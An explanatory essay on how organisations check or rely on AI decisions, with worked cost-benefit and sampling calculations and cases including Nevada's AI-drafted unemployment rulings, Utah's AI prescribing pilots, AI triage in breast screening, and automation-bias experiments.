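# Human verification versus reliance in oversight of AI decisions

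## Checking an AI's decision and relying on it

People can check an AI system's decision or recommendation against the evidence, or they can act on it without checking. Every large organisation does both, because it cannot check everything and some errors are too serious to let through. Organisations differ in whom they require to check, and on what grounds everyone else may rely on the output without checking it.

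An office that hears appeals over unemployment benefit might use an AI system to draft 10,000 decisions. Four people could look at a draft. The caseworker can open the file, read the claimant's evidence and compare it with the draft. The supervisor sees decisions that the caseworker has already signed, and can reopen any that look odd. The auditor reviews a sample months later. The head of the office sees monthly totals and is responsible for all 10,000 decisions, but has most likely read none of them.

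Nevada has set up a similar arrangement for unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google system that goes through the material from an appeal hearing, looks up the law and writes a ruling, which a state employee known as a referee must sign. Under the contract, the system had to produce rulings that state workers judged correct nine times in ten. If it met that standard exactly, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts would be wrong, with nothing to show which ones.

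Verification means checking a particular output against evidence other than the output itself, before it takes effect or soon after. To verify a draft, a caseworker has to compare it with a source such as the hearing transcript. Reading the draft twice and finding it fluent is not enough. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and 45 failed. An official who studies only the summary cannot see what it omits.

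Reliance is acting on an output without inspecting it, because of trust in the system or in someone else's check, though researchers often use the word for any acceptance of an output, inspected or not. Reliance is not a fault in itself, but it becomes over-reliance when a person acts on wrong outputs that they could have caught. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) instead counts people as over-reliant when they follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve better alone. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a caseworker who is worse than the system at weighing evidence passes a draft that cites a repealed statute. This is over-reliance under the first definition, because a minute with the statute book would have exposed the error, but it might not be under the second, because the caseworker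 might have done no better alone.

### Three grounds for acting on a draft

An office worker who lets an AI's decision go out can justify doing so by saying that they checked it, that the system has a good record, or that a colleague was responsible for checking it.

A reviewer who inspects an AI's draft learns about that draft, and the inspection is only as good as the evidence the reviewer consulted. A track record shows only how the system performs on average. If the system is right nine times in ten, most of its drafts are probably sound, but the record doesn't help a reviewer find the ones that aren't. A record also covers only the kind of work that produced it. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from long ones.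 The lawyer's good experience with the summaries does not carry over to the arguments, and the underlying model may have changed in the meantime. A record based on approvals also depends partly on how carefully people checked, since, as Williams warns, a high rate of acceptance on first review may come from a reliable tool or from a lenient reviewer.

A colleague's check is only as reliable as the work behind it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts are wrong and that the caseworkers, reading the files, catch 800 of them. A supervisor who passes everything they sign lets through 200 errors, which may be tolerable. Now suppose that the caseworkers sign too quickly to catch any errors, because they know that a supervisor looks at everything afterwards. If the supervisor still passes whatever they sign, all 1,000 errors go out, as many as if the office had employed no checkers, and each has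 two names on it. The supervisor relies on the caseworkers' signatures in both cases, but in the second a signature is no evidence that a draft is correct.

Organisations have relied on human checks that reviewers could not or did not carry out. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare records between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. A written rule may not prevent such failures. Williams cites *Withers v. City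 of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though his or her firm had a policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

Nobody in such a place need be lazy or gullible. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Write *a* for the AI's chance of getting the task right, *w* for the worker's, and *c* for the share of the AI's errors that checking catches. The worker redoes by hand whatever the check catches, so the chance that a delegated task ends well is

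*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*.

With the paper's illustrative values, unchecked delegation succeeds 65% of the time (*a* = 0.65), working by hand 75% (*w* = 0.75), and delegation with a perfect check about 91%. Checking has to catch about 38% of the errors before delegation beats working by hand. But checking takes the worker effort, and the institution may lose far more than the worker does from an error that slips through. So the worker's best choice can be to delegate and check too little, even where the institution would have done better without the AI. This can happen even if the worker is unbiased and has no mistaken belief about the system. The best choice can also change abruptly with checking skill, so two workers of nearly equal skill can settle into quite different habits.

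Organisations try to prevent this with designated checkers and chains of responsibility. A designated checker is a named person or role with the duty to verify a defined kind of output and the authority to stop it. A chain of responsibility is the sequence of people through whom a decision passes, each answerable for one part of it and relying on the others for the rest. In the benefits office, the caseworker might answer for the facts, the supervisor for consistency between cases, and the head for the choice of system. The supervisor may then rely on the caseworker for the facts, provided the caseworker knows that nobody else is responsible for them.

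### Trust, misuse and disuse

Whether staff check an AI's decision or rely on it depends on more than how much they trust it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but whether people act on those intentions also depends on their workload, the time available and their confidence in their own ability.

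A caseworker may think highly of the system and still write decisions by hand because using it takes more effort than it saves. Another may think it dangerous and still approve forty drafts in a morning because forty are due. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make a related point about tests of AI skill, which is that knowing that models invent things is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure. A training course on the failings of AI could change what staff think without changing what they do. To find out whether people are checking, an office has to look for evidence, such as whether they opened source documents or altered drafts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of people who receive false answers from AI advisors and finds that nearly all measure reliance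 in some way, but many do not measure verification.

Trust still matters because it substitutes for direct supervision where that is impractical. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust when it falls short of them. Trust can also be more or less specific to one function of a system. During testing, Nevada's tool at times referred to the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director says the agency has fixed these faults. A referee who knew of them had good reason to look up every statute, however well the tool scored overall.

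The standard terms for how people misjudge their reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In a benefits office, disuse can harm claimants by delaying their cases. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* put the state's backlog at over 10,000 appeals and the average case at three hours by hand. If referees redid every AI draft from scratch at that pace, they would need 30,000 hours.

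Parasuraman and Riley note that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers ignore how rarely the thing they want to detect occurs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system flags 90 of those along with 5% of the honest ones. That makes 495 false flags, so fewer than one flag in six is right. A caseworker who learns to ignore the flags is responding sensibly to a badly set alarm. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard to human performance and leave the operator with the rest.

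Automation bias, a frequent cause of misuse, is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Experimenters have measured it in several professions. Outside the laboratory it is harder to establish than many accounts imply, because people would also follow a system frequently if it were usually right. The EDPS briefing cites the police in Durham, England, as a classic case. In 2017 they began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers, who still made the final decision, frequently followed the score. Showing bias would require cases where the score was wrong and the officers could have known it.

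### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Officials who introduce such systems usually promise that a human will stay in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that people use the phrase both for a worker who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose to reserve "in the loop" for a person who works as a gate, meaning that the system can't produce a decision without their contribution. They use "on the loop" for a person who works as a switch, meaning that they can step in but the system carries on by default if they don't. The distinction is useful because it specifies what happens when the human does nothing, but it doesn't establish whether their involvement is worthwhile. Baum and Laux say explicitly that the human needs capacity, information and authority as well as the right position.

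In Nevada, a referee must approve AI-drafted decisions on unemployment appeals. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission from the state's employment agency, called the tool "human-in-the-loop by design" and said referees keep full authority over every decision. It didn't list what a referee must reread or set a minimum time for review. Officials have given very different estimates of that time. One told Route Fifty, for *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), that a referee could spend three to five minutes going back through a draft. A spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that review could add 10 to 30 minutes. Over 10,000 drafts, review would take 500 hours at the lowest estimate and 5,000 at the highest, and either would fit the agency's description of "human-in-the-loop by design."

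Reviewers can also lack the evidence they need to check a decision. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical staff member who sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. They cannot see why the system chose its category, have dozens of cases waiting, and get through them fastest by approving. A diagram of the workflow would still show a human decision point.

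Reviewers may also lack the authority in practice to override an AI's decision. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisors had the formal power to override it. But according to the EDPS briefing, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

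The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests how much detail the phrase would need. Its items include written task descriptions that mention the power to override, a maximum workload per shift, and authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. The checklist is a non-binding self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

### Why nobody can check everything

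An office could try to avoid the whole problem by verifying every draft. Volume is the first obstacle. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) puts it in a short formula. Let *m* be the share of checking that software can do, *V* the staff time available, *k* the staff time that each output needs and *G* the number of outputs. When staff time runs short, the share of checking that gets done is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*kG*).

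If software handles a fifth of the checking and staff can cover half of the rest, the share of outputs checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of outputs doubles and the staff stays the same, the share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. The formula measures only checking capacity, so the unchecked outputs may still be good. But an AI system makes it cheap to raise the number of outputs, *G*, while the capacity to verify them, *V*, consists of trained people. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that software companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to verify the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the resulting bottleneck does not stop deployment, because the cost of automating falls faster than the cost of verifying and organisations respond by letting unverified work through.

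Other decisions take effect too quickly for a person to check them first. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, though a person can set the braking thresholds in advance and revise them later. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial control in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which the EDPS briefing quotes. The plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to monitor it and cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly.

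The remaining obstacle is that some outputs take as long to check as to produce. Williams separates errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, where something is missing. A referee can look up a wrong citation in a minute. But nothing in the draft shows that the system never read a document, so the referee can find the gap only by going through the file again, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Lawyers know this as the verification-value paradox, in which the effort of checking by hand can cancel most of the gain. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* thought the plan would deliver the promised savings only "if the review is very cursory".

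The agency's figures support this for simple appeals but are less clear about the rest. An unaided referee takes between 10 minutes and several hours to make a ruling. Reviewing a draft takes 10 to 30 minutes, so in the easiest cases review takes at least as long as ruling unaided. The time savings have to come from the long cases, where the files are thickest and a missing document is hardest to notice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research finding that people tend to rely on an AI more when checking it takes more effort, so referees may well check these long cases least carefully.

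## Deciding which AI decisions a person should check

An office that cannot check every AI draft needs a way to choose which ones to check. One way is to weigh the drawbacks of a check against its benefits. A check takes staff time and occasionally turns a correct decision into a wrong one, but it also stops some wrong decisions.

### When a check pays for itself

A draft in the benefits office has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong decision that goes out causes a loss *L*. If nobody checks the draft, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.

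Now suppose that a caseworker checks the draft, at a cost of *c*. The caseworker catches a share *d* of wrong drafts, which is the detection rate, so the expected loss from errors falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. But caseworkers make mistakes too. Let *f* be the chance that they overturn a draft that was right, and *K* the loss when they do. With a check, the expected cost is

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*.

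The check is worthwhile if this comes to less than *p* × *L*. Subtracting the errors that slip through from both sides leaves a simple rule, which is to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents. The right side is the price of checking, including the harm that checkers do.

Suppose that an uncaught error costs 5,000 dollars, a check costs 20, and wrongly overturning a good draft costs 1,000. Caseworkers catch 70% of errors and overturn 1% of good drafts. If 2% of drafts are wrong, checking a draft saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 5,000 = 70 dollars in errors and costs 20 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.8 dollars. The office should therefore check all 10,000 drafts, which saves it about 400,000 dollars overall. If only 0.5% of drafts are wrong, each check saves 17.5 dollars in errors but still costs about 30, so checking everything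 loses money. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.85%.

The result depends heavily on whose losses the office counts. A wrongful refusal may cost a claimant months of rent and cost the office almost nothing. If the office counted only its own loss, at 500 dollars, the left side at a 2% error rate would be 7, and under the same rule it would check nothing.

### Sorting cases by risk

At an error rate of 0.5%, the 10,000 drafts contain 50 errors. Checking every draft is too expensive, but the office may be able to guess where the errors are and use triage, which means sorting cases by risk so that some get more human inspection than others. Suppose software flags 1,000 drafts as risky, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. The error rate among the flagged drafts is 4%, so each check prevents 140 dollars of loss on average and costs 29.60 dollars. Among the other 9,000 drafts,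 the error rate is about 0.1%, so each check prevents less than 4 dollars of loss on average and costs 30 dollars.

| Policy at a 0.5% error rate | Errors caught | Errors that go out | Right drafts overturned | Net saving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Check all 10,000 | 35 | 15 | about 100 | −124,500 |
| Check the 1,000 flagged | 28 | 22 | about 10 | 110,400 |

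Checking every decision catches the most errors, but it also overturns almost three good decisions for every bad one it stops. Triage catches 28 errors with a tenth of the work. It misses 22, including 10 among the decisions that nobody checks.

Checking the drafts that software flags is worthwhile even if the software finds errors only about twice as well as chance. A random pile of 1,000 drafts would contain about 5 errors, and checking a pile of that size is worthwhile if it contains 9 or more.

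### Where the rule breaks down

The rule requires an error rate, and nobody knows the error rate of a new system. An average rate can also mislead. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims come from people who worked in two states, and the system gets a tenth of them wrong. Those 20 errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate, which may stay well under the break-even point. Within this group, however, a check costs 29 dollars and prevents an average loss of 350 dollars. Triage would solve the problem if the software flagged these claims as risky, but software that shares the drafting system's blind spot will leave them unchecked.

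The rule also treats each draft separately, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a system relies on a repealed statute in 40 drafts, a caseworker who catches the error in one can then find it in the other 39, so the formula greatly undervalues that first check. For the same reason, a few early checks on each type of case can be a better use of time than many checks on the most common type.

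The rule also doesn't account for whether harm can be reversed. Because it multiplies harm by probability, it treats one loss of 5 million dollars the same as a thousand losses of 5,000. An office can repay a benefit that it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction. Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under supervision, but according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is more reluctant to test a use when a mistake could do more serious or less reversible damage. The most serious case is the reported use of sample checks on a targeting system in Gaza, because an acceptable average error rate doesn't protect a person whom the system wrongly marks.

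Caseworkers may not keep catching 70% of errors. People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a more accurate system can reduce the value of checking both by making fewer errors and by lowering the share that people catch. Even at a 2% error rate, checking is no longer worthwhile once caseworkers catch fewer than about 30% of the errors.

### When checkers choose how hard to look

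The detection rate depends on the worker's skill and on how much effort they choose to put into checking. The model by Huang and colleagues, whose formula for the success of a delegated task appeared earlier, includes this choice. For each task, a worker chooses the probability of handing it to the AI and how hard to check the result. Workers differ in two abilities. Execution efficiency reduces the effort of doing the task by hand, and verification reliability raises the share of errors that a given amount of checking catches. Each extra bit of checking catches fewer errors than the one before.

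In the basic model, the worker's payoff is the value of getting the task right minus the effort spent. This payoff changes linearly with the probability of delegating, so it is best to delegate either always or never. That leaves three options: doing the work by hand, delegating without checking, and delegating with some checking.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker's interest can differ from the institution's. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. With the success rates given earlier, delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, from 75% by hand to 65% for the AI. This lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units, so a worker who would spend more effort than that doing the task by hand is better off delegating. The institution loses 2.6 units, and the saved effort is worth at most 1.5 units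 to it, because it values each unit of effort at 0.3 and the task never takes more than 5.

A better AI can make results worse. Suppose a worker is poor at checking the AI's decisions, and doing the task by hand takes them 1 unit of effort. With a weaker AI, they do the task by hand and succeed 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating without checking takes only 0.7 units, so they do that instead and succeed 70% of the time.

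Getting better at checking can also lower a worker's success rate, within a narrow range. The paper's equations imply that a worker with the original AI, who again needs 1 unit of effort, does everything by hand until their verification reliability reaches about 0.35 on the paper's scale. They then delegate everything and check it, catching about 35% of the errors. They would need to catch 38% to match manual work, so their success rate falls from 75% to 74%. A little more skill would bring it back up.

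These predictions follow from the model's assumptions, and the evidence for them is thin so far. Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician in a set of chest X-ray data, where success meant matching experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. The clinician's average time per case was about a third lower with the AI. According to the fitted model, this clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone. But there were only 38 cases, so the gap between working alone and working with the AI is just two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and claim no causal effect.

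In the model, an institution that can observe checking can reward it directly, which widens the range of workers who check and shrinks the range in which AI lowers quality. A fixed bonus for correct results has more uneven effects, because it changes the behaviour of only some workers. Tight time limits and an inflated opinion of the AI both make people more likely to delegate or to check less. An office that uses a detection rate of 70% in the checking rule should therefore have measured that rate under its caseworkers' normal workload and incentives.

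### Estimating the error rate from a sample

An office that doesn't know its error rate can estimate an upper limit by checking a random sample. Suppose caseworkers examine *n* drafts and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small error rates that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 drafts without an error, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000, that it is below about 0.3%.

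In the benefits example, checking every draft stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 0.85%. To be confident that the rate is that low, the office would need a sample of about 350 drafts with no errors. It may not get one, because even if the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 350 drafts is only about 17%. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the sample size, so the office would then need roughly 550 drafts to be equally confident.

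The bound also assumes that whoever examines the sample catches every error. If they catch only 70%, the office needs a clean sample of 500 rather than 350 to support the same conclusion. The office should therefore check sampled drafts more slowly and thoroughly than ordinary ones, since it will use the result to decide how to treat thousands of others. A sample of the drafts that staff happened to open, or of last year's drafts from an older model, doesn't support the conclusion at all.

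After the office decides to stop checking everything, a small random sample of the unflagged drafts is the only regular evidence of what triage misses. In the example, checking 500 of the 9,000 unflagged drafts would probably turn up no errors. The upper bound on the error rate would then be 0.6%, which is low enough to leave the rest unchecked. That bound would still allow for as many as 54 errors among the 9,000, though the true number is 10.

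### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Nolla Health, the company behind it, plans to loosen physician review over three stages, which Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the middle-stage reviews are daily.

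The state describes the stages differently in its published answers. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on after "hundreds of cases" if the physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no hard stops. A hard stop is an automatic rule that blocks a patient or refers them to a doctor, for example because they are pregnant or have severe acne. Reviews then become weekly, and later monthly, and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. Full review resumes after a critical failure or a severe adverse event.

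If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable for acne because the potential harm is small. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and a patient who reacts badly can usually stop using a cream. Because the patient can stop, later review is also more useful here than it would be for a drug that does its damage in one dose.

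The miss rate for hard stops needs its own calculation. Suppose 5% of patients should be stopped. A sample of 500 would include about 25 of them, and even if the system caught all 25, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this error, because a system could wrongly treat all of those patients and still agree with physicians 95% of the time.

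A 95% agreement target is also weaker than it sounds when the sample is small. A system with a long-run agreement rate of only 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Later, if the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked a tenth of them, finding no errors in a month's checks would be consistent with up to 30 errors among all that month's prescriptions. The evidence would build up over several months, but only if neither the system nor its patients changed much.

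Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the pilot. It is hard to say how many of the rest were errors, because physicians also disagree with each other. An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs, shows how much this disagreement matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two judged the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

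Out of every 100 renewals the system recommended, the first physician held back 9, and the second would have let about 6 of those through. If those 6 were sound, the first physicians were overturning roughly 6% of good recommendations. Raising the figure in the benefits example from 1% to 6% would increase the cost of a check from 29.8 to 78.8 dollars at a 2% error rate, which is more than the 70 dollars of harm the check prevents. This comparison overstates the harm in Utah, where a request for more information harms a patient less than a refusal does. But an office that never measures how often its checkers overturn good decisions may be checking too much without knowing it.

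Physicians also thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and passed to a doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the state's medical board, reports that overall, clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. That suggests the system performs about as well as a typical reviewer, but it doesn't show that either is right. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. In January 2026 a state spokesperson had given Axios a much higher figure, saying the system's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The two figures probably measure different things, since the later one covers only the renewals the system recommended.

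Utah has also changed how it counts cases in the renewal pilot. Under the original agreement, the system could leave full review after 250 prescriptions in total. That is little more than one prescription for each of the 191 drugs, so a clean record would have provided almost no evidence about the rarer ones. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications and must approve each group before it leaves full review. If all 250 were clean, the bound for that group would be 1.2%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan that included reviewing another 1,000 cases after the fact. If those were clean too, the bound for all 1,250 cases together would be 0.24%.

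Any such count will miss some risks. About three months into the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and physicians disagreed and rated their risk as minor to moderate at worst. The office also said that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to manipulate the system. A random sample of ordinary patients would rarely include such an attempt. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after the system went live.

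### AI triage in breast screening

The best evidence on triage comes from breast screening. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, which is expensive because radiologists are scarce and the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

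Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It also marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest, so the score determined only whether a mammogram got a second human reader.

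ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results as a 44% reduction in screen reading and a 29% increase in cancers detected. That reduction implies an average of about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, so roughly one examination in eight got a second reader.

Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met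 that standard.

Some coverage went further, such as ecancer's report that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That figure is the difference between the two observed rates, but the interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does support the more limited conclusion that removing most second readings, with this software helping the remaining reader, did not cause a large increase in missed cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were large enough to be past the early stage (38 against 48), but the researchers present those comparisons as descriptive.

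Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI caught more cancers without noticeably more false alarms. Together with the interval rates, the sensitivity figures imply about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Many of these may have been worth finding early, and sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules. Longer follow-up would show how many lives the extra detection saves, if any.

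The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks on the images. A hospital that used the risk scores to send most mammograms to a single radiologist, but didn't show the marks, would be relying on an arrangement that MASAI did not test.

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each of the 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI, and 260,739 women had such an examination.

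The software labelled more than half of examinations as normal, which helped radiologists get through them faster. It also had a safety net, an alert that appeared when a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could then look again or dismiss the alert. Here the AI checks the human, and the alert can't influence the radiologist's first judgment because it comes afterwards.

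Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women for further tests with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Because radiologists chose when to use the tool, the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination and for the software's rating of it. They could not rule out other differences between the groups, and they did not report interval cancers, so the study did not directly measure what screening missed.

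PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI for cutting the number of readers, because PRAIM did not reduce it. Its results still give some idea of what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the software labelled normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers in those examinations, and without a reading these women would have received a clear result. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses of cancers that the radiologist had been about to miss.

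## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

The checking rule for the benefits office assumed that caseworkers catch 70% of wrong drafts and overturn 1% of good ones. Researchers have measured such rates since the 1990s, usually by planting errors in an automated system's output and counting how many people notice. Most detection rates they have found are below 70%, and some are close to 20%.

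### Wrong instructions and missing alarms

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran flight-simulation experiments with NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on some of this work, separates two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not announce it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary information. Both terms describe mistakes by the person who is supposed to be checking, whereas Williams uses them for faults in an AI's text.

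In one experiment, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

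Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six.

Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for unaided students. An airline that looked only at these totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would not notice that people had become much worse at handling the few events where the aid failed.

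The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time, so overrating it does not explain these results. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They resemble the caseworkers who sign quickly because a supervisor will look afterwards, though a correlation among 39 students can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

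People may follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the gauges, because they look but give the gauges too little weight, or because they look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in. A reminder to check would help only with the first.

### Steady automation and rare errors

Attention also fades with time. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated plane for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at high or low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

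After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant group had consistently poor automation, so high reliability alone does not explain the difference. When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The lapses therefore depended on competing work, which most reviewers have. A referee who checks drafts between hearings is more like the participants who also had to steer.

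People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target among other objects in simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers, who are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

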